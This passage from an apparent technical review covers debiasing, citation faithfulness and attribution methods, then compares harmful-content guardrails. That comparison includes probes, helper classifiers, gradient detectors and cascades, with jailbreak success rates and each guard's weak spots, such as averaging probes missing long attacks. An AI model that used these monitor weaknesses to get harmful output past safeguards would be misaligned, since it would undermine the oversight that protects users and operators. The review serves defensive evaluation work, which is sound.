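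Changing the weights doesn't reliably beat prompting either. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared four prompting methods with four training methods. One of its tests uses questions that don't contain enough information to answer. For example, a person who jogs and a person who uses a wheelchair share an office, and the model has to say which one is productive. Llama-3.1 8B avoided the stereotyped answer 52% of the time with no intervention, 83% when told to reason step by step to avoid bias, and 59% after the better of two kinds of fine-tuning. Subtracting a biased model's weight changes also reached 83%, but lowered accuracy on a test of cause and effect by 34 points. Prompting had a higher average than training in all six models that received both.

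However, the scoring makes some of these methods look fairer than they are. Xu and colleagues count an answer as unbiased if it goes against the stereotype, even when nothing in the question supports it. A model that always called the wheelchair user productive would score 100% but fail a counterfactual test, much like the hiring models that favoured Black and female candidates.

The claim that white-box methods are better therefore holds for one kind of edit in one set of hiring tests but fails for several other methods and tasks. Edits may also change behaviour unintentionally. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three open-weight models and found that steering any one behaviour had widespread side effects.

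An operator with only API access can correct some bias, but an instruction that worked with one model or prompt may not work with another. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that none of the debiasing prompts it tested consistently stopped bias from carrying over across models. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports that drawing attention to gender in a prompt can change the measured bias and sometimes reverse it. The operator therefore needs to run paired tests with the full prompt they use, and repeat them whenever the prompt or the model changes.

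### When fairness requires group information

Removing group information fits the view that a person's group should never affect a decision. It doesn't guarantee demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups. Suppose a job requires a certificate that 50 of 100 applicants from one group have, but only 30 of 100 from another. A model that selects everyone with the certificate and no one else would pass every name-swap test, yet its selection rates would be 50% and 30%. To equalise them, the employer would have to take group membership into account, for example by recruiting more widely or by setting different thresholds for each group, which may be illegal.

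Another definition requires qualified people in each group to have the same chance of selection. To test this, an operator has to know who was qualified, which they can't learn from access to the model. Measuring any of these gaps in real use also requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to, which is another way fairness and privacy can conflict.

Identical treatment can be unfair. Wang and colleagues note that US disability law emphasises reasonable accommodation as well as equal treatment. If a long illness explains a gap in someone's employment, a screener that ignores the illness may treat the gap as a sign of low commitment. In medicine, Ahsan and Wallace warn that enforcing demographic parity can discard relevant clinical information, because some conditions are more common in some populations. They wanted to remove race only where it was irrelevant to the task, which requires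 a medical judgement for each task.

### Bias towards popular hypotheses and positive results

Demographic tests also miss biases that matter in research. Changing an author's name, for example, would reveal whether a model favors certain authors, but not whether it favors a popular theory. Pantha and colleagues point out that scientific bias often means giving too much weight to certain hypotheses, established institutions or positive results. They also warn that models tend to be overly optimistic, which can make them understate risks.

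A research group could adapt the counterfactual test by giving a model two descriptions of a study with the same methods, one reporting an effect and the other reporting none. If the model rates the methods higher when the study finds an effect, it is biased towards positive results. The group could run this test through an ordinary API.

Some bias may be harder to correct because it comes from the published record. If 20 teams test a drug and only the five that find a benefit publish their results, a model can summarise every available paper accurately and still make the drug look better than it is. Neither a prompt nor an edit to the activations can supply the 15 missing results. Someone would have to look for them in trial registries or ask the teams.

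## Attribution: what access is needed to show where an answer came from

Suppose an assistant answers that *The Origin of Species* appeared in 1859 and cites an encyclopaedia entry. A reader might ask whether the entry gives that date (support), whether the model took the date from the entry or had learned it in training (reliance), and, if it had learned it in training, which texts contained it. People use "attribution" for all three. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) separates corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused it.

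*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between a correct citation and a faithful one with a question about the capital of Germany. The model has one document stating that Berlin is the capital and another praising Berlin's night life. Only the first would be a correct citation, but the model may have already known the answer and picked a document that agreed with it, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The paper counts a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A faithful answer and a post-rationalized one can be identical word for word, so reading them is not enough to tell them apart.

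### Checking whether a document supports a statement

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defines two common measures of support. Citation recall is the share of statements that have at least one citation and are fully supported by their cited passages taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to a fully supported statement. If the cited passages together don't fully support a statement, all its citations fail. Otherwise, a citation fails if its passage doesn't support the statement alone and the remaining passages support it without that passage.

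| Statement | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The book appeared in 1859 | A gives the date; B describes Darwin's garden | 1 | A: 1; B: 0 |
| John Murray published it in London | C names Murray but no city | 0 | C: 0 |
| Darwin was 50 when it appeared | D gives his date of birth; E gives the day of publication | 1 | D: 1; E: 1 |

In this invented example, recall is 2/3, or 67%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. Passages D and E both count because the statement needs both. Passage C supports half of its statement but scores the same as an irrelevant page. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

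A helper model checks whether the cited passages imply each statement. It needs only the answer and the passages, so black-box access to the guarded model is enough. The resulting score, citation recall, can also be used to improve answers. When Gao and colleagues sampled four answers per question from ChatGPT and kept the one with the highest citation recall, average recall on one dataset rose from 73.6% to 84.8%. Some of this gain is automatic because they used the same score to select and grade answers, but human raters also found the citations better. When ChatGPT answered from memory and software attached the best-matching passages afterwards, recall was only 26.7%.

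Automatic checkers make mistakes too. *GANDR* (2026) compares a checker for legal answers with two law-trained annotators on 148 claims. About 80% of the claims the checker flagged were questionable, and it caught 87.5% of the questionable ones. However, the sample contained equal numbers of the checker's four verdicts, three of which are flags. In ordinary use, the checker would presumably pass most claims, so it would miss a larger share of the questionable ones. Partial support seems to be the hardest case. The checker in *AtomCite* (2026) caught 97% to 99% of the errors human annotators confirmed, and every error it missed was a claim the cited page partly supported.

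### How often citations are wrong

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) reports that human raters found citations fully supported 58.7% of the statements from Bing Chat and 68.7% of those from perplexity.ai. Newer systems search much more, but their citations still often fail. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, then checked whether each cited page opened, was on topic and supported the claim. The table shows results for five of the models.

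| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported the claims they were attached to fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Over 92% of links still opened and led to relevant pages, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would have missed the problem.

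These figures may make the models look worse than they are. The software that extracts the claims applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some the model may not have meant to cite. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites another audit that classed only about 11% of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported. Error rates probably depend heavily on how auditors divide text into claims and how strictly they judge them, so it's safer to compare models within one audit than across several.

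Some cited pages don't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and research agents, mostly from 2025. Between 5% and 18% of the links didn't open, and 3% to 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, which suggests that the model invented them, though a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented. Giving three models a tool to check their own links cut the share of dead links to below 1%. The true rate is probably one or two points higher, because the tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, and a check of 600 of these suggests that about one in nine was dead.

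Comparing answers can expose invented references without a web search. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports a check of 69,557 references from ten commercial models. Accuracy rose from 28.6% to 88.9% for references that recurred when the researchers repeated a request, and from 16.5% to 95.6% for those that at least three models cited. Both checks need only black-box access, but they test whether a reference is real, not whether it supports the claim.

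Finding out where an error began requires access to more than the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) examines three open-source research systems in which some agents search, others take notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences. The note-taking agent in Nvidia's AI-Q, which draws on many documents, made mistakes in 71%. The orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, and most of those were missing or incomplete citations rather than invented facts.

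Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and gave it original snippets instead of notes, which raised citation recall by about 5 points. Their automatic labels matched human judgement on only 76% of 50 sentences, so the percentages are approximate. The diagnosis requires the messages that agents send each other, but no access to model internals. A team that runs the system has those messages, while a customer of a hosted research service may see only the report.

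### Testing reliance by changing the documents

Wallat and colleagues tested reliance in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. After the model had answered a question from five Wikipedia passages, they copied a few words of a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", into another document and asked again. The copied words added no facts, so the model had no good reason to cite them. It cited the altered document in 12% of cases when they had chosen the document at random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

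These percentages leave out the 30% to 37% of answers in which the original statement didn't reappear. If none of those cited the planted text, the 57% would fall to between 36% and 40%.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and counted every answer. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. When they added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead. The model switched its citation to the text with the planted words for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, the dataset Wallat and colleagues used, and for between 2.9% and 14.8% on three other datasets.

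Khan and Bhuyan also ran the test without planting anything. When an answer had already cited the document for another claim, the new answer cited it somewhere 100% of the time without planting and 79% to 90% of the time with it, so the high rate with planting isn't evidence of widespread post-rationalization. Counting only citations for the planted claim, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points. They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None was more faithful overall, so training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to teach it to cite faithfully.

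The test measures how easily a model can be led to cite a passage because it contains matching words, so the result does not mean that one in seven ordinary citations is unfaithful. A model may have answered from memory even if it ignores the planted words, and it may have relied on the right passage before anyone changed the documents even if it follows them.

Another test changes the source. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) required seven open-weight models to name the legal authority behind each verdict, and the models named the correct one 67% to 100% of the time. In one set of questions, the models had to say what a US court decided, based on an excerpt that cites an earlier case. When the researchers replaced the earlier case's name with "Doe v. Roe", the models changed their answers at most 22% of the time. This is limited evidence that the models didn't rely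 on the cited case, because the rest of the excerpt stayed the same and may have been enough to identify the right answer, and because there were only about 30 cases per model.

An operator can run either test with black-box access, provided they control the documents in the prompt.

### Removing passages and measuring the change

If a passage led the model to make a statement, removing the passage should make the statement less likely. For passage *i*, a simple score is:

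drop(i) = ln P(statement | all passages) − ln P(statement | all passages except i)

Suppose the model gives "1859" a probability of 0.80 with every passage present, 0.10 without the encyclopaedia entry and 0.78 without a page about Darwin's garden. The drops in natural log probability are 2.08 and 0.03, so the answer depended heavily on the entry and barely on the garden page. If the probability without the entry had been 0.75, the drop would have been 0.06. The model might have learned the date in training, or another passage might have contained it.

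Removing one passage at a time can't separate those two explanations, and it needs a run of the model for every passage. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of passages or sentences instead. They then fit this formula to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the original statement, and vᵢ is 1 if source *i* is present and 0 if it isn't. The fitted weight wᵢ is the source's score. If two sources give the same date, some runs will lack both, and the drop in probability shows that they matter. Usually only a few sources matter, so the fitting method pushes most weights to zero, which lets it work with few runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

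Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared this method with several others that need different kinds of access.

| Method | What it uses | Access to the guarded model |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, or removing one source at a time | The probability of a fixed statement under altered prompts | Gray-box |
| Attention | How much attention the model pays to each source | White-box |
| Gradients | How strongly the statement's probability responds to small changes in a source's embeddings | White-box |
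| Similarity | How close the source and the statement are in meaning | Black-box |

ContextCite needs the probability of the original statement, so an API that returns log-probabilities only for newly generated text isn't enough. The same limit applies to a perplexity filter that uses the guarded model. With black-box access, an operator could instead remove a passage, sample several answers, and count how often the statement reappears, though this would take many more runs.

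On two small open-weight models and three datasets, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat the alternatives, including those that need deeper access. Attention-based attribution came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

A passage can influence a statement without supporting it, for example when the model misreads the passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this to catch errors by asking Llama-3-8B whether its statement followed from the sentences with the highest attribution scores. Giving the model only those sentences detected wrong answers better than giving it the whole context.

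In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) argue that faithfulness isn't observable from inputs and outputs alone. That is true of a single answer, but removing or altering documents does provide evidence of cause and effect. White-box access can add an explanation of how the model decides to cite. They ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on each question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied activations from one run into the other and measured how much of the tendency to cite came back:

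score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the logit of the bracket that opens a citation minus the logit of a full stop. If the difference is 3 with the relevant document, −1 with the irrelevant one and 1 after copying, the score is 0.5, so the copied activations restored half of the tendency to open a citation.

The model's citations depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. This is a shallow cue, since a document can mention Uganda without naming its capital. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the relevant parts of the network by 20%, more than 90% of missing citations were restored in a simple test. On harder questions with several documents, the share of answers that cited exactly the right ones rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

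### Tracing an answer to the training data

Removing passages from a prompt can't identify the texts from which a model learned a fact. The direct test would be to retrain the model without a given text, but doing this for each text would be far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the effect from gradients instead. If the model took one more small training step on text *z*, its error on answer *a* would change by roughly:

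change in error ≈ −η × (gradient for a · gradient for z)

Here η is the step size, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For a model with only two weights and gradients of (0.5, −0.2) and (0.4, 0.1), the product is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18, which is positive, so training on *z* makes the answer more likely. A full influence function also accounts for how the weights interact, using a table with a row and a column for every weight. For seven billion weights, the table would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

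Influence functions require the weights, to calculate the gradients, and the training texts. Someone who downloads an open-weight model whose developer kept the data private can't use this method. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) consider it too computationally demanding for training sets of trillions of tokens, even for someone who has both.

An alternative is to search the training data for exact matches, as OLMoTrace does. It covers all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, which the model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published. An index sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, so the software can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps those that are long or contain rare words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each.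 Tracing an answer took about 4.5 seconds, with answers averaging 458 tokens.

OLMoTrace needs the model's answer and the training data, but not the weights. It therefore combines black-box access with outside-the-box access. A training document that contains a phrase from the answer may not be where the model learned that phrase, because the model could have learned it from another copy or from different wording. Liu and colleagues warn against treating these documents as causes of the answer or as citations for it.

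### What a plagiarism check can show

Plagiarism detection relies on similar comparisons. A match shows that an answer shares wording with a document, but not that the document was the original source, that the model learned the wording there, or that anyone did anything wrong. The match could be a common phrase or a properly credited quotation.

A check that finds no match can only rule out copying from the texts it searched. If it searched the whole training set for exact matches, the model didn't copy a long passage from that set word for word, but could still have paraphrased one. Small changes can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source well below where a rival method did, because every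 new name interrupts the match. An exact-match check would also miss many of the important cases in research, where ideas need credit even when the wording is new.

### One column for several questions

Pantha and colleagues define attribution as giving proper credit to original sources, and their recommendations include linking models to citation databases such as PubMed. The attribution column in their grid doesn't show whether a strategy is meant to check that a source supports the answer, that the model relied on that source, or that the answer came from training data. It also has no entry for removing passages, estimating influence or searching the training set. The access an operator needs depends on which of these three things they want to check.

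| Question | Method | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the document support the statement? | Citation checking | The answer and the document |
| Did the model rely on the document? | Planting or altering text | Black-box access and control of the documents |
| Did the model rely on the document? | Removing passages | Gray-box access, including the probability of a chosen text |
| How does the model decide to cite? | Copying activations between runs | White-box access |
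| Which training texts influenced the answer? | Influence functions | White-box access and the training data |
| Which training texts share its wording? | Text matching | The answer and the training data |

A scientist who wants to check a claim before repeating it needs only the answer and the cited paper. A developer whose assistant keeps repeating a retracted finding needs to know whether the model is relying on a retrieved document, which is easy to replace, or on its training. An author who suspects that a company trained a model on their book may get strong evidence if the model reproduces long passages. If it doesn't, the author can find out only from the company's training data.

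## Harmful content: what deeper access adds in accuracy, delay and cost

Detectors inside and outside the model can both classify requests and answers as harmful or harmless, so researchers can run them on the same examples and compare how many attacks they stop, how often they block harmless requests, and how much time and computing they use.

A helper model such as Llama Guard checks for harmful content from outside the protected model, so it needs only black-box access. Probes and gradient-based detectors need white-box access because they use the model's internals. GradSafe, for example, pairs the prompt with a compliant reply, calculates the resulting gradients and compares them with those of known unsafe prompts.

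### Thirteen set-ups against nine attacks

In *SoK*, the source of the six-part classification described earlier, Wang and colleagues also tested nine guardrails in 13 set-ups on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used nine attacks, including manual, optimisation-based, generation-based, implicit and multi-turn ones. GPT-4o graded each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. They measured false alarms with 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful.

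The table shows some of the results. The second column of percentages leaves out one adaptive multi-turn attack, for reasons explained below. The last column is an estimate, because the paper gives only the highest false positive rate (22.1%) and a scaled score for each guardrail. The estimate assumes that the best guardrail flagged no harmless prompts.

| Guardrail | What it uses | Average attack success | Average without one attack | Harmful-looking but harmless prompts flagged |
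|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 23.7% | 15.2% | — |
| GuardReasoner on prompts | Text | 13.5% | 3.7% | About 10% |
| GuardReasoner on answers | Text | 14.1% | 4.0% | About 2% |
| WildGuard on prompts | Text | 14.3% | 4.1% | About 12% |
| Gradient Cuff | Gradients | 14.8% | 8.6% | About 10% |
| Prompt Guard | Text | 16.3% | 7.0% | About 2% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 22.4% | 13.4% | About 3% |
| Llama Guard on answers | Text | 22.5% | 13.3% | About 1% |
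| SmoothLLM | Text | 30.3% | 23.5% | About 11% |

Performance varies much more within each access group than between the best safeguards in each group. Gradient Cuff comes close to the best text-reading guardrails, while GradSafe barely improves on having no guardrail. SmoothLLM did worse than no guardrail, mostly because one multi-turn attack succeeded 89% of the time with it and 23% without it.

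Much of Gradient Cuff's good average also comes from its result against the adaptive multi-turn attack, which succeeded 91% of the time against the unguarded model. Gradient Cuff cut this to 64%, while every helper model left it at 91% or more. With that attack excluded from the average, seven of the text-reading set-ups did better than Gradient Cuff.

The advantage also disappeared on Vicuna-13B, an older model with weaker safety training, where the same attack succeeded 93% of the time despite Gradient Cuff. Across all nine attacks on Vicuna, the average success rate was 62% with no guardrail (the paper reports 64.9%, but its nine rates average 62.3%). It was 41% with Gradient Cuff, 64% with GradSafe and 16% with GuardReasoner applied to prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that gradient-based guardrails depend on how well the guarded model has learned to recognise harm. A helper model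 is trained separately, so it can protect a weak model better.

Text-reading guards vary just as much in other tests. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compared several guards, each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. WildGuard caught at least 97.5% of harmful prompts in every combination of datasets. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% when the harmless prompts were ordinary, but only 15% to 31% when they sounded harmful.

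Llama-3-8B dates from 2024 and is small by current standards, so attack success rates measured on it are a poor guide to today's models. The experiment also included no probes, so it provides little evidence about the white-box detectors that companies deploy.

### How the ranking depends on its weights

*SoK* also ranks the 13 set-ups by a composite of five measures: attack success, the share of attacks the guardrail itself lets through, delay, memory and false positives. It scales each measure so that the best guardrail gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

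scaled score = (worst − x) / (worst − best)

For attack success, Gradient Cuff scores (0.303 − 0.148) / (0.303 − 0.135) = 0.92. The composite is the plain average of the five scores. Two measure defence, two measure computing overhead and one measures false positives, so false positives make up only a fifth of the composite.

Prompt Guard, a classifier with 86 million weights, comes first with 0.83, and GuardReasoner on answers comes 11th with 0.57. GuardReasoner has nearly the best defence and few false positives, but it scores zero for both delay and memory. If a company counted only attack success and false positives, weighted equally, GuardReasoner on answers would come first with 0.94, followed by WildGuard on answers and then Prompt Guard.

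The scaling can also be misleading, because a guardrail's score depends on which others are in the test. Most set-ups added at most about half a second of delay. GuardReasoner was slower because it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

A newer design has removed most of that delay. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a guard that reasons in its activations instead of in written text. Its 8-billion-parameter version took 57 milliseconds per check and had an F1 score of 82.8 on harmful requests, compared with 792 milliseconds and 81.0 for GuardReasoner. The ranking does not include this guard.

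White-box detectors aren't always light, either. GradSafe used more memory than Llama Guard, SelfDefend or WildGuard, all of which load a separate language model.

### Activations and text after similar training

Probes are the more promising white-box design, and they win some comparisons by a large margin. Alfano and colleagues compared their probe for cyber misuse with Kimi K3, a large language model prompted to judge the text. They set the thresholds so that each classifier flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set.

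| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe was much better than Kimi K3, a prompted model, at finding where in a session the harm occurred. This matters if the operator wants to stop one action and let the rest of the work continue. The two were almost equal at deciding whether a session contained any harm. Kimi K3 raised fewer false alarms on ordinary coding, although it judged whole sessions there while the probe scored every token. On isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other prompted models did slightly better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed.

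Training may explain much of the probe's lead. The probe was trained on about a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow. A fair test of the effect of access would give both detectors the same examples.

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared 38 ways of reading the activations of 15 open models with simple text classifiers. They trained the classifiers on the same examples as the activation probes and tested everything on reworded prompts. Probes that read the activations at the end of the user's request did about as well as classifiers that saw only a numerical summary of the text. Latent Guard, an existing activation-based detector, ranked harmful prompts less accurately than a classifier based on word frequencies in every model they tested.

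Activations just before the model begins its reply worked better. At the same false positive rate as the model's own refusals, detectors using these activations caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%. But their scores closely followed the model's decision to refuse, and some of the extra cases were refusals that the keyword-based labels had missed. A prompt that makes the model willing to comply also lowers the detector's score, so the detector is least useful on the harmful prompts that the model would answer, which are the ones the operator most needs to catch.

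Cunningham and colleagues made a similar comparison at Anthropic, using about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with two text classifiers trained on similar data. The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as many as the larger one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions.

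An operator without white-box access to the guarded model can still use activations from another model. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes TACIT, a detector that feeds a record of an agent's actions to a small open model and classifies that model's activations. On records from five other agents, including ones running on GPT-4o and o3-mini, it scored more than 24 points higher than the best text guard. Training explains most of this gap too. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole small model instead, average scores for the two base models they tried were about 84 and 86, compared with 86 and 85 for TACIT's probe on the unchanged models.

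Token probabilities can also be enough. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports a gray-box detector, LADE, that needs no safety training. Using the output probabilities of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it classified 96.9% of requests correctly, compared with 94.7% for WildGuard. This is one result on one model, but it fits the general pattern that deeper access seems to add little accuracy once training is similar. The clearer benefit of deeper access is that it takes far fewer resources to reach a given accuracy.

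### Delay on a working server

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

This should make the delay tiny. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) gives a simple model of it, where T is the time each part takes:

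time with a helper model = T(model) + T(helper)

time with a probe = max(T(model), T(probe))

The second formula assumes that the probe runs while the model generates. The paper's probes took under 1 millisecond and generation took 50 to 500 milliseconds, so the formula gives an added delay of zero. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* measured about 4 milliseconds for a probe that shares the model's computation, and 50 to 90 milliseconds for separate guards with seven to nine billion weights.

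A busy server adds overhead that the formula leaves out. Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on the same four GPUs as the guarded model and held back each token until its score arrived. With 64 users at once, the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the server's output fell by 4.8%. Moving the probe to a fifth GPU cut the loss to 0.6%, but the operator must then pay for 25% more GPUs. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, reports an overhead below 0.5% for its own probes.

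*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that lets operators run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe can stop the request before the next token, so generation has to wait for it. An asynchronous probe scores tokens in the background and adds no delay to the response, but the user may already have read the harmful part when the alert comes. An operator who chooses inline probes must also decide whether to let the text through or stop it if a probe takes too long.

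Helper models still have some practical advantages over probes. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out that a helper model can screen a prompt before the guarded model starts processing it, which a probe can't do. A probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so Ant Group had to adapt SingProbe to each of the 29 models it covers. A company that switches between several models could use the same helper model for all of them.

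### Long inputs

A detector that works on short prompts can fail badly on long ones. Kramár and colleagues tested probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on cyberattack requests hidden in large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

A probe that averages its scores can miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt. If 50 harmful tokens score 5 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is about −0.9997, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected instead calculates a weighted average in each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. In this example, a window full of harmful tokens would score 5 however long the prompt was.

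They compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they prompted to judge the text.

| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red-teaming attacks missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
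| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Probe design matters far more here than the level of access, which is the same for both probes. The selected probe handled long attacks without training on long examples. An older design also did well after training on long prompts, but that training cost 22 times as much.

Flash was better at detecting multi-turn and automated attacks, and the probe was better at detecting long attacks and known jailbreaks. The paper combines the results in a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash scored 2.04%, the selected probe 2.64% and the averaging probe 6.18%. The best probes therefore came close to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro rank ahead of every probe in the paper's table,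 although its text states that one of the probes outperformed all the language models.

### A cheap check followed by an expensive one

An operator can combine a probe and a helper model in a cascade. A detector that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate detector.

| Step | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 99,900 |
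| The probe escalates 95% of harmful and 5% of harmless exchanges | 95 | 4,995 |
| The larger classifier blocks 95% of harmful and 1% of harmless exchanges it receives | 90 | 50 |

The larger classifier runs 5,090 times instead of 100,000. At one cent per run, the cost falls from $1,000 to about $51, plus the small cost of the probe. The probe alone would have blocked nearly 5,000 harmless exchanges, but in a cascade its false alarms only trigger a second check. The operator can therefore set the probe's threshold low, which is important because the larger classifier never runs on the five harmful exchanges that the probe missed.

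The average cost per exchange is:

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each detector once, and e is the share of exchanges that the first detector escalates to the second. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade from two text classifiers. The first cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second costs 1 per run, the average cost per exchange is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, and the first classifier accounts for 77% of it. They then replaced the first classifier with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run and escalated 5.5% of traffic. The average falls to about 0.055, or an eighth of the previous cost, which matches the saving they report.

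Their paper compares four systems. The oldest had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The next used a single classifier that read each answer together with its prompt, because testers had found attacks that looked harmless when separate classifiers judged the prompt and answer. The "serious jailbreaks" in the table are attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

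| System | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

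The final system costs about 43 times less than the single classifier. A newer classifier and more efficient software account for roughly a factor of three of that saving, so the rest comes from the cascade and the probe. The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for an earlier system, but the 0.38% comes from a previous paper. The closest comparison in the table is 0.073%, and the two middle systems refused less often than the final one.

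The evidence on security is weaker than the evidence on cost. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. They found one, but the difference could be due to chance. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards for testers changed over time.

Kramár and colleagues use a probe with two thresholds. It passes inputs that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the higher one and sends the rest to a language model. With Flash as the language model, this combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Deferring about 8% of inputs to the language model gave a lower error than either detector achieved alone, although most of the error bars overlap.

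Companies use the same idea to monitor their own work. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI checks its models' activations at every token and sends anomalies to automated investigators, which look for data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to bypass safeguards.

### Why different detectors combine well

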